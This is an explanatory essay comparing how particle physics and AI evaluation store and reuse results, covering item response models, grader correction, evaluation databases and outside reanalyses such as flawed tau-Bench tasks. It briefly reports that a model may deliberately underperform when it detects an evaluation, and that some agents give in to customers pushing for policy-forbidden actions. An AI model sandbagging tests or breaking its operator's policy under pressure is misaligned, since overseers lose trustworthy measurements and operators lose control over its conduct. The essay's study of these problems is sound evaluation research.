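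Even a better model has to guess when a paper is ambiguous. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, a case study from November 2026, avoids this by giving an agent the steps and conventions it needs to rebuild a published result. The study calls for tests on a large set of old analyses, with the published numbers hidden from the agents. These tests would show how often agents can rebuild a result from the paper alone.

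Where experiments have released collision events, an agent can also run a new analysis from scratch. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) had Claude carry out complete analyses of public data from CMS and two LEP experiments. The agents chose the selections, estimated backgrounds and uncertainties, and drafted papers. People intervened at only one point, to approve the analysis before the agents looked at the real data. One result was a new measurement of how particles radiate inside jets at LEP. Moreno and colleagues say that experts must check such work thoroughly before anyone treats it as a scientific result. But the code exists from the start, so later users do not have to reconstruct the definitions from a paper.

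Economics gives an idea of what agents can do when authors routinely deposit their code and data. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied a language model to 4,452 replication packages from five journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, though a discrepancy may not affect an article's conclusions. It also found ways to make a calculation more than ten times faster in 496 articles and developed a new extension of the analysis in 923. Few LHC analyses have a public package on which to try this.

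Agents may also make preservation less work for the experiments. Diefenbacher and colleagues think an agent should be able to recast an analysis from thousands of pages of barely organised documentation, the source code and the settings. If so, analysts could hand over their working files without spending weeks tidying them. The collaboration would still have to permit the release, and somebody would have to save the files before the team broke up.

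A collaboration could also run a system like AgentRivet on a draft paper. If several runs interpret the same sentence differently, as they did with the CMS remark about merging particles, the analysts can correct the sentence while they still remember what they did.

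## What are the counterparts in an AI evaluation?

Most of what the collider experiments release has a rough counterpart in an AI evaluation. MLOps Community's *Where's Your Pre-registration* (2025), a post by a physicist who moved into AI research, compares how the two fields test their claims. High-energy physicists write down in detail what they expect to see before anyone turns on the accelerator. The physicist complains that AI researchers abandon a benchmark once models do well on it, and that the models may have seen the questions in training. The post is about rigour, not reuse, so the pairings in the table below are new.

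| Particle physics | AI evaluation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| HEPData record | Item-level results with the test conditions | An item is closer to a single event than to a bin |
| Rivet routine | Harness task that accepts any model | The task produces new data, not a prediction for old data |
| Detector response | Combined effect of prompt, scaffold and grader | Prompt and scaffold also change what the model does |
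| New theory | New model, or new explanation of a score | Only an explanation can be tested on existing results |
| Statistical model | Item response model with terms for the test conditions | Few parameters have an independent measurement |

### Matching the parts

A benchmark's headline score is like a total event count. To test an idea the original evaluators did not consider, an outsider needs the breakdown, which in AI means the result on every item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that a release should include the items, test conditions, model responses and scores. Its proposed format keeps the original item separate from the text the model received, since a harness may have added instructions or examples.

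Item-level results also provide the information that a covariance matrix would. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 items correctly and model B answers 65. The standard error of the difference depends on which items each model solved, and this can't be recovered from the two averages. It is about 2 points if B solves everything that A solves plus five more, but nearly 7 points if B solves 25 items that A misses and A solves 20 that B misses.

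A Rivet routine works with any event generator, and a harness can likewise send the same items to any model with a suitable interface and grade the answers in the same way. But a Rivet user compares the generator's output with data the experiment has already taken, whereas running a harness on a new model reruns the evaluation, and the old results serve only for comparison.

A new explanation of an old score is therefore a closer counterpart to a new theory than a new model is. For example, somebody might suspect that an agent passed its coding tasks by copying fixes from the project's history. This predicts which items the agent should have passed and what its logs should contain, and the existing records may contradict it. The physicist's point about stating expectations in advance applies here because, although the experimenters in a recast chose their selections before the theorist got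 involved, someone who has already read an agent's logs can easily find an explanation that fits them by accident. They should test that explanation on logs they have not yet read.

The prompt, scaffold and grader come between a model's ability and its score, as a detector comes between a collision and the data. In cases that Kirgis and colleagues collected, adding missing tools frequently improved performance by more than 10%, and a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The grader is most like a detector because it registers a response that already exists. A prompt or scaffold affects the response itself, so it also resembles the accelerator's settings.

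### The item response model

The counterpart of a published likelihood comes from educational testing. Item response theory relates a test-taker's chance of success on an item to the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. In its two-parameter form, the probability that model i answers item j correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

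Here θ_i is the model's ability and b_j is the item's difficulty. The discrimination a_j is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The function σ converts any number into a probability.

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If the item's discrimination, a, is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a model one unit below succeeds 27% of the time. If a is 2, the figures are 88% and 12%, so the item separates the two models better. If a is close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well on the item. If a is negative, stronger models do worse, which may mean that the answer key is wrong.

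The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded results:

$$L = \prod_i \prod_j P_{ij}^{\,y_{ij}}\,(1 - P_{ij})^{1 - y_{ij}}$$

where y_ij is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. HistFactory multiplies Poisson probabilities of event counts in much the same way. The abilities are usually the parameters of interest, and the difficulties and discriminations are nuisance parameters. A calibration error in HistFactory has an auxiliary measurement to constrain it, but an item's difficulty normally has none, so the fit has to infer it from how the models did. The scale is also arbitrary. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

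An outsider can add a new explanation to this likelihood much as a physicist patches in a new signal. To test one model for contamination, they can replace its ability θ with θ + μz_j, where z_j is 1 for items that were public before the model was trained and 0 for the others. If μ is 0, publication made no difference. A clearly positive μ means the model does better on the public items than expected from their difficulty for other models. This works only if the other models had not seen the same items, because otherwise the items would look easy.

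Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They could predict a model's performance using 1 to 3% of the items and detect when the underlying model had changed. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) suggests applying this approach to dispositions, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer under social pressure.

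AI benchmarks usually have few test-takers and many items, the reverse of human tests. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. Some standard fitting methods became infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Anyone who publishes fitted item difficulties should therefore also publish the models' responses, so that others can refit the difficulties as more models become available.

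### Adding the prompt and scaffold

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split an agent's ability into one part for the language model and another for the scaffold. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, adds a term for the particular combination of the two. With a further term for the prompt, the probability of a right answer becomes

$$\pi = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i + \gamma_s + \delta_{is} + \phi_p - b_j)\big)$$

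where γ_s is the effect of scaffold s, φ_p is the effect of prompt p, and δ_is is whatever model i gains or loses in scaffold s beyond their separate effects. In physics terms, γ and φ would be detector effects that are the same for every theory, and δ would be one that depends on the theory.

Bulut estimated the model and scaffold terms from 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Each run pairs a model with a scaffold. Bulut gave every item the same discrimination. A two-parameter fit without the scaffold terms described the data better, but its ability estimates correlated at 0.995 with those from the simpler version.

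Across all runs, differences between models accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, differences between scaffolds for 38%, and particular combinations of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so it is hard to tell from the data whether those models are strong or just have good scaffolds. When Bulut kept only the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, the shares changed to 81%, 14% and 5%. These estimates are rough, with a 95% interval for the scaffold share from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, has much more overlap and gave a similar split of 88%, 8% and 4%.

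On this evidence, the scaffold mostly helps or hinders all models alike, so it is a reasonably consistent "detector". One exception is EPAM's agent, with which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, but GPT-4o scored only 26%, compared with 38 to 39% in two other scaffolds. The estimates are also not causal, because the teams chose which model to put in which scaffold. An evaluator can partly solve this by running every new model in one fixed reference scaffold, much as physicists calibrate a detector with a known process.

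Bulut also found two runs whose item-level files contradicted their reported scores. One had a reported score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as failed. Keeping both runs would have made the variance of the combination term more than five times as large. As with the faulty HEPData tables, a format check might have missed the problem, but comparing the files with the published scores revealed it.

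### Correcting for the grader

The grader adds its errors after the model has answered. If it accepts a right answer with probability q₁ and rejects a wrong one with probability q₀, then

$$P(\text{accepted}) = q_1\,\pi + (1 - q_0)(1 - \pi)$$

The same relation holds for the averages over a whole benchmark. Suppose an evaluation reports a success rate of 30%, and its grader accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Solving for the true rate gives

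$$\pi = \frac{0.30 - 0.10}{0.95 - 0.10} = \frac{0.20}{0.85} \approx 23.5\%$$

Of 1,000 responses, about 235 are right, and the grader accepts 224 of them. It also accepts 76 of the 765 wrong ones, so about a quarter of the reported successes are false.

This is unfolding with two bins, "right" and "wrong", and a response matrix made of the grader's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes the correction from a 1978 method for imperfect medical tests and estimates q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set that people have also graded. The direction of the bias depends on the true score. With the error rates in the example, the grader overstates success rates below two thirds and understates those above, so a true 90% would appear as 86.5%.

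As in physics, the correction makes the uncertainty larger. If people check 100 right and 100 wrong answers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected rate of 23.5% a 95% interval of about ± 6 points. The uncorrected 30% would have an interval of only ± 3 points, which does not contain the best estimate of the true rate. About 70% of the variance comes from checking only 100 wrong answers. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot to find out which kind of answer needs more checking.

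This correction assumes that the grader has the same error rates for every model. Suppose a second model also has a true success rate of 23.5%, but its wrong answers are more persuasive and the grader accepts 20% of them. It would score about 38%, which the first model's error rates would correct to 33%, so the second model would wrongly appear better. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives the size of this kind of error for benchmarks with several graders. If σ²_sj is the variance caused by graders favouring particular systems and n_j is the number of graders, this variance contributes σ²_sj / n_j to the error. This term doesn't depend on the number of items, so a longer benchmark doesn't reduce it. Physicists have the same problem with a miscalibrated detector, since collecting more collisions doesn't reduce a shared calibration error.

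For graders that give marks on a scale, educational testers use a different formula, the many-facet Rasch model. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes how this model subtracts each grader's severity λ from the test-taker's ability, just as it subtracts the item's difficulty, so a strict grader has the same effect as a harder item.

These corrections are still uncommon. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), researchers routinely treat raw grader scores as estimates of a model's quality, without correcting them or giving a confidence interval. An outsider can correct an old result only if the original evaluators published the grader's error rates or released enough responses for people to regrade.

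### Hierarchical models already in use

An evaluation may contain repeated attempts at an item, items within a topic, and topics within a broader domain. Hierarchical models estimate all these levels together. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, developed a framework for this at the UK AI Security Institute. In simplified notation, their model for a system's results in several domains is

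$$k_d \sim \text{Binomial}(n_d, p_d), \qquad \log\frac{p_d}{1 - p_d} = \beta_d, \qquad \beta_d \sim \text{Normal}(m, \tau)$$

where k_d is the number of correct answers out of n_d in domain d. The last part makes a domain's level β_d less plausible the further it lies from the overall level m. It acts like a constraint term in HistFactory, except that the fit also estimates how much the domains vary (τ). A domain with only a few items moves strongly towards the overall level, and one with thousands hardly moves. Luettgau and colleagues call this partial pooling and recommend it especially for expensive agent evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

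In one example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated success rate of 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, because there are more reasoning items. The hierarchical model puts the overall level midway between the two domains. This is a sensible estimate of how Claude does in a typical domain, but two domains are very few for estimating how much domains vary, so the result depends heavily on the priors, the assumptions made before seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues state their priors openly, and someone with the item-level data could change them and refit the model.

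The *HiBayES* software is designed for logs from Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation harness. The institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents a related framework that assesses how reliable a grader is while answering the main research question.

The US standards agency NIST uses similar models. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Two AI models may differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. NIST analysed 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that an average can hide different patterns. The AI models scored about 83% on both a set of logic questions and a set of questions about tables. Their results varied more between attempts at the same question on the logic set, and more from one question to another on the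 tables set. An outsider needs the result of every attempt to see this difference.

### Publication changes the next model

Publishing a measurement doesn't change how protons collide, but when evaluators publish their test items, a developer may train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident. Educational testers also face this problem, and according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, their professional standards require them to protect test content because exposure changes what the scores mean.

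In the item response model, exposure makes an item easier for some models than for others. For example, a model of ability 0 has a 27% chance of passing an item with a = 1 and b = 1. If a later model of the same ability has seen the answers to such items and passes 73% of them, a fit that uses the old difficulties will put its ability at 2. The published difficulties were correct when they were estimated, but they no longer apply. Evaluators can keep items secret or replace them, though both limit reuse.

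Publication has a milder effect in particle physics, where an event generator's agreement with the measurements used to tune it is not an independent test. But tuning a generator cannot change what the LHC records next year. AI models can also behave differently because they are being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model may deliberately underperform when it detects an evaluation.

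### A closed model cannot be simulated

Anyone can simulate a new physics theory with public software, even if its inventor objects or has left physics. A closed AI model has no comparable description from which outsiders could work out its answers. Only its weights determine those answers, and outsiders can query the model only while its owner offers access.

Statistical predictions are a limited substitute. Bulut predicted the scores of SWE-bench runs that were left out of the fit. When the fit included both the model and the scaffold, but never together, the prediction was off by 7.4 percentage points on average, about the same as using the model's average in other scaffolds (7.2). When the fit included neither, the error was 11.7 points, practically the same as guessing the average of all runs. The item response model describes systems that somebody has already tested, but unlike a physics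 theory, it cannot derive the results of a new one. Closed models hinder the other kind of reuse less, because an outsider can still test a new explanation on the models' recorded answers.

### No agreed theory of the measurement

In lecture slides, Brenner (2025) lists the main sources of systematic error in a collider analysis. Three are theoretical, including the structure of the proton, and two are experimental (detector simulation and particle reconstruction). Physicists largely agree on what the detector does, though they may argue about the size of each error, and they can test it with particles whose properties they already know. For example, they know the mass of the Z boson, so they can use its decays into electrons to check whether the energy scale is right.

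AI evaluators have no model with a known amount of "reasoning ability" to use in this way. They can calibrate a grader against people, but that only establishes whether an answer is right, not whether right answers to these items amount to reasoning. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that benchmark designers often do not define the ability they want to measure or justify their choice of items. Even an item's difficulty is uncertain. NIST's difficulty estimates for the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, were only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned.

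Supersymmetry defines what a neutralino is and predicts its effects in many different experiments, even though physicists cannot observe one directly either. By contrast, θ is defined only by the items in the fit. The basic model assumes that a single ability underlies the answers, and it will produce a value for θ even if the items measure a mixture of knowledge, reading comprehension and willingness to follow the answer format. Researchers can test this assumption with item-level data by checking whether the items fall into groups on which different AI models do well. This may show that a benchmark measures two things, but people still have to decide what to call them.

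## Where are AI evaluation results stored for reuse?

AI evaluation has no single database like HEPData, but several projects fill parts of its role. Every Eval Ever collects scores in a common format, and OpenEval collects models' answers to individual items. The closest counterparts to Rivet are shared harnesses and task collections such as Inspect Evals and HELM, whose code anyone can run on a new model. A few leaderboards also publish the logs behind their scores.

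### One model, two scores

A stored score is of little use without the conditions of the test. The AI platform Hugging Face used to run a ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its users noticed that LLaMA 65B, then the top model, scored far lower on the MMLU benchmark there than in the paper that introduced the model. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* tested the same models on the same questions with three different programs.

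| Program | An answer counts as right if | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | The model finds the right letter more probable than the other three | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM | The model writes the right letter | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| LM Evaluation Harness, January 2023 | The model finds the full text of the right answer the most probable | 48.8% | 52.7% |

The original MMLU code can still mark a model correct when its most probable next word is "Zygote", because the code compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM would mark it wrong. The prompts also differed slightly; the LM Evaluation Harness, for example, left out the line that names the subject. LLaMA 65B scores more than 6 points higher than Falcon 40B with HELM but about 4 points lower with the LM Evaluation Harness. Volunteers later changed the harness to match the original code, so anyone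 who reuses one of its MMLU scores needs to know which version of the harness produced it, as with Rivet.

### The Every Eval Ever format

Every Eval Ever grew out of a workshop at a 2024 machine learning conference, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, and launched in February 2026. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe the format, which they developed with feedback from about 150 researchers. Each evaluation run has its own JSON file. Here is a shortened example with invented values:

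```json
{
  "evaluation_id": "science-quiz/example-lab/model-x/1770000000",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"},
  "model_info": {
    "id": "example-lab/model-x",
    "inference_platform": "example-cloud"},
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "science-quiz",
    "metric_config": {"lower_is_better": false},
    "score_details": {"score": 0.62},
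    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {"temperature": 0, "max_tokens": 2048}}}],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": {"format": "jsonl"}
}
```

The format has five blocks of information:

- **Source:** who produced the result, whether they also developed the model, and whether the score comes from an actual run or from a paper or leaderboard.
- **Model:** which model it was and which service or software ran it. The same weights can give different results on different services.
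- **Configuration:** settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's outputs are.
- **Results:** each score and how to read it. A score of 0.31 would be good on a test that measures toxicity but poor on a coding test.
- **Item-level data:** an optional second file with the prompt, response, reference answer and score for every item. For an agent, it contains the full sequence of messages and tool calls.

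Different sources may number the same items differently, so the item-level file has a field for a hash (a short code calculated from the prompt and the reference answer) that lets users match items by their content.

Contributors can create these files with converters that translate the output of HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect, and volunteers have added others for leaderboards such as SWE-bench Verified. A program then checks that each submission has the required fields and the right types of data, and warns about likely duplicates. A maintainer reviews the submission before adding it to the database. As at HEPData, a wrongly copied number could still pass the format check.

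Nobody can edit a record after acceptance, because that could change the data behind a published analysis. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one stays with a link to its replacement. If the source data prove faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a reason. Batzner and colleagues had not yet needed to settle a dispute over a contribution. If two valid runs give different results, the maintainers keep both and do not decide which is right, so both LLaMA 65B scores are in the database.

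By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 formats. The model count is probably too high because sources spell the same name differently. The list of the most frequently tested models includes "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" as separate entries, with about 600 results each, and also has an entry for "Human".

### What the records leave out

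About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research preprints, and another 12% from Hugging Face. Contributors therefore collected much of the database from existing publications, as HEPData's staff did for decades, and can't fill in settings that are missing from those publications.

Batzner and colleagues measured how often each field is filled in, weighting every format equally. The model's name is always recorded, and the metric has an identifier in 77% of cases. The temperature and the maximum response length are each recorded in only 23% of cases, and the inference platform (the service that ran the model) in 27%. When every result is weighted equally instead, the platform is missing or unknown in 98% of cases, so the largest sources almost never include it.

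*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) makes such gaps visible to people who look up a score. It combines results from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and information about the models. It first merges different names for the same model, then places each score in a hierarchy, because a claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is ambiguous. In this example, 0.994 is the accuracy that the company Artificial Analysis reported on the advanced part of MATH-500, one of several benchmarks in the MATH family.

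A card shows whether the settings needed for a rerun are missing, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports of it differ, but it gives no grade. Researchers can see the missing fields by name. The default view, for policymakers and other non-specialists, uses sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

Rerunning an ordinary test requires at least the temperature and the maximum response length. Rerunning an agent evaluation also requires the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits. This minimum excludes the random seed and the hardware, yet 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the required settings. No agent result included the plan or the limits.

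The gaps are worst when developers test their own models. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an independent evaluator had reported on. For these pairs, the developers reported none of the basic settings, and the independent evaluators reported 17% of them on average. For 98.2% of all pairs, only one party had reported a result, so a reader usually has nothing to compare it with.

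### One entry per item

Every Eval Ever organises its data by run. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduces the OpenEval repository, which organises data by item instead. Each item's entry contains the responses of all the models tested on it, each with one or more scores, so a researcher can see in one place which models fail a particular question. When somebody tests a new model, its responses go under the existing items.

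OpenEval contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, an average of about 67 responses per item. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, and 11 is very few for estimating how difficult an item is. Some of the data came from HELM, and the project is developing a general converter that uses AI to handle other formats.

The paper argues that evaluators should publish item-level data with their scores by default, whenever law and ethics permit. Every evaluation run already produces this data, but evaluators routinely discard it after calculating the average. Saving it then takes far less work than reconstructing a collider analysis years later. Publishing it is harder when the test items are secret. OpenEval and Every Eval Ever are working together to add OpenEval's results to the larger database.

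### Keeping evaluation code working

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a set of examples for the Inspect harness and grew to more than 120 evaluations. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers in five-week programmes rewrote published benchmarks for it. To test each rewritten benchmark, they ran a leading model on it and checked that the score was within 5% of the published one. Larger differences were fairly common, because papers often omitted the temperature or the exact model version.

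This check is fairly weak because volunteers often tested only 10 to 20% of the items or stopped at $100 to save money. For example, if a model scores 50% on a 500-item benchmark, its score on a random sample of 50 items would be off by more than 5 percentage points nearly half the time, even if the code were perfect. Volunteers also read the logs to find faults such as broken tools, and this may be the better test.

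The collection became hard to maintain because all its evaluations were in one package. If two evaluations need different versions of the same software, a user can't easily install both. An update to Hugging Face's software stopped some evaluations from working, according to Arcadia Impact's *inspect evals*, a funding proposal by the organisation that then managed the collection. Other updates may change a result without anyone noticing.

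On 8 May 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting new evaluations into the package. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. Each entry refers to a fixed version of the code, and Inspect Evals changes that version only on request. An update to one evaluation can no longer break another, and authors can share their work without a long review. But the maintainers make only minimal checks, and each author has to keep their own code working. Only approved contributors may now change the code in the original package, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released in November. Others can report a problem and upload logs that show it.

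Rivet's team, by contrast, still maintains the official routines itself. This is easier in physics because most routines need only Rivet and a file of simulated events. An AI evaluation may need a dataset from one website, a software container from another, a second model to grade the answers, and continued access to the model under test.

Active support for Stanford University's HELM has ended. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained it since 1 June 2026 and add no new evaluations. The core software will probably work for a long time, but individual tests may break when companies change their interfaces or withdraw models. The Open LLM Leaderboard closed after evaluating more than 11,000 models, but Hugging Face keeps an archive of it.

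The LM Evaluation Harness, by the non-profit lab EleutherAI, is still active, with a new release in May 2026. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) deposited that release, *lm-evaluation-harness*, in the Zenodo repository under the contributors' names. In August 2025, EleutherAI had warned in its *lm-eval v0.4.9.1 Release Notes* (2025) that some coming changes might not be compatible with earlier versions. A fixed copy lets a researcher repeat an old test with the same code.

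### Leaderboards that publish logs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) combines a harness with a store of logs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues describe it in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). They built it because agent evaluations were slow and hard to compare. Getting a single benchmark to work could take a week. Only two of the nine benchmarks they chose had ever been used to test four or more of their models with the same scaffold.

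HAL's harness can run any agent that has a simple Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. It spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines and records every model call and its cost. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 task attempts for about $40,000 and released all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Even these logs may not identify a model exactly, because some companies replace the weights behind a model's name without notice.

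HAL has since grown. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 attempts with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are still missing because agent evaluations are expensive. In 2025 Kapoor and colleagues planned to maintain HAL for another two years.

Outside teams run their own agents on SWE-bench and submit the results to a public repository. Every Eval Ever's converter extracts the share of issues solved and details of the agent from these submissions. Relying on outside teams brings in a wide variety of agents and requires little of the organisers, but the quality of the files depends on each team, and Bulut found two faulty ones. HAL's own team runs its evaluations in a common harness, so its records are more consistent.

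### Who deposits, who pays and who gets credit?

| | HEPData | Every Eval Ever | Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who deposits | The experiment that made the measurement | Anyone, often from published papers | Authors of evaluations, who keep the code themselves |
| Who checks | Software and a reviewer from the experiment | Software and a project maintainer | Maintainers, with minimal checks on new entries |
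| Who pays | A British public funder | Contributors give their time, and Hugging Face hosts the data | In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and private donors |
| What depositors get | A DOI for each record and table | Co-authorship of a paper for substantial contributions | A page in the public documentation |

HEPData's reviewer can ask the person who did the analysis about a strange number, but a maintainer of Every Eval Ever usually can't, because the contributor may not have been involved in the evaluation. Records that come straight from an evaluation harness avoid much of this problem because the software has already saved the settings.

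The code collections are short of money too. In September 2025 Arcadia Impact had a three-month contract with the UK AI Security Institute worth £53,000. It had asked for enough to employ three full-time staff and got enough for 1.2, down from 1.5. This gave it about two thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer bug reports and code submissions promptly. Private donors then provided $50,000 to cover the gap. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, said a large funder should be giving the project hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. HEPData is also short of staff but has lasted about fifty years.

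Arcadia Impact also says that people who write evaluations have too little incentive to test their code thoroughly. Government institutes and other users then have to check it themselves, often repeating each other's work. Physicists who write Rivet routines face the same problem.

Every Eval Ever tries to reward contributors by listing their names and making those who contribute substantially to a release co-authors of the accompanying paper. But this credit goes to whoever converts and uploads the results, who may not be the person who ran the tests. Organisations that submit through their own Hugging Face account get a "verified" mark next to their results, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. The coalition, which runs Every Eval Ever, has built a tool that copies scores on four popular benchmarks to the models' Hugging Face pages,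 with a link to the full record.

Many people go to these pages to choose a model, which gives evaluators an audience. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* requires only the benchmark, the task and the score. A developer benefits from a high score whether or not anyone knows the temperature used, which may be why developers leave out so many settings. Developers can also hide other people's scores on their own models' pages, but they can't remove the records from Every Eval Ever.

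Another reason to store results is the cost of repeating them. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in Every Eval Ever would cost between $4,000 and $370,000. They assume 230,000 runs of 1,000 items each, with about 100 tokens of input and 20 of output per item. The lowest figure, which they consider unrealistic, is for a very cheap model with no AI grader. The highest, $1.60 per run, is for an expensive model with 60% more tokens to allow for grading. The estimate leaves out agents, reasoning models and repeated attempts, which would cost far more.

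When a test costs $1.60, a researcher who needs one result may find it easier to repeat the test than to work out the settings of an old one. Testing agents costs much more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the total cost of 242 agent runs on HAL at about $46,000, or $190 per run. Testing one agent on all the HAL benchmarks in that study typically costs about $800, so a researcher who can use HAL's existing logs saves a substantial amount.

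## What have outsiders found by reusing AI evaluations?

A researcher with item-level results can sometimes settle a question that the published scores leave open, without running a model again. Suppose two models have taken the same 1,000-item benchmark, and model A got 800 items right while model B got 770. Someone who has only these totals must treat the two scores as unrelated. The standard error of the difference is then

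$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{1000} + \frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{1000}} \approx 0.018$$

A's lead of 0.03 is 1.6 standard deviations. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten.

Now suppose the item-level results are available. Both models solved 740 items, both failed 170, only A solved 60, and only B solved 30. The 910 items on which the models agree don't help to rank them, so the comparison uses only the other 90. If the models were equally good, each of those 90 would be as likely to have been solved by A as by B, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √90, or about 9.5. The actual difference is 30, or 3.2 standard deviations. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 600 times.

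The first calculation is too conservative because it assumes that the models succeed and fail independently. Independent models with these scores would disagree on about 338 items, not 90. Both calculations also assume that the answer key is correct.

### Flawed tasks in a customer-service test

τ-Bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, tests agents on customer-service work. In its airline version, a language model plays the customer. The agent has to follow a policy document while it looks up and changes bookings in a database. A common score, called pass^5, is the estimated share of tasks on which an agent would succeed five times out of five. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every attempt would score only 59%.

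Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first looked for tasks that agents almost never passed and on which stronger agents did relatively worse, a sign that the task might be flawed. Two language models then read the logs and flagged failures that seemed to be caused by the benchmark, and the researchers checked each question by hand.

Outsiders found flaws in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. In nine, the expected actions contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had faults in the database, tools or grading. For example, a tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price. Without the 25 flawed tasks, the models' mean pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

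These two figures imply a mean of only 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so removing those tasks was bound to nearly double the score. The instructions for the language models excluded runs that had passed, so the search could have missed tasks that accepted a wrong action. In that case, 40.0% might be too high.

Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their analysis that a team at Amazon AGI had already found many of the same flaws. Amazon's list had 24 tasks, and 20 of them were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list of 25. Two random lists of these lengths would share about 12. The language models flagged more tasks, 35 for GPT-5 and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the human check made a difference.

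Kirgis and colleagues produced the runs themselves with the HAL harness, but they relied on the public benchmark, including its policy, database and expected actions. They needed these to show that an agent marked wrong had followed the rules. Their analysis showed that the original scores did not accurately measure what the agents could do.

The corrected scores also don't show how often a model gives in when a customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Customers do this in 13 of the 25 sound tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

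### What do the items measure?

MMLU-Pro is a revision of the MMLU question set. To make the questions harder and less noisy, its designers added more wrong options and had experts review the items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* tests how well this worked, using OpenEval's records of 72 models from after June 2024 on 1,000 items. For each item, it calculates the share of models that answered correctly and the correlation between a model's success on that item and its score on the others.

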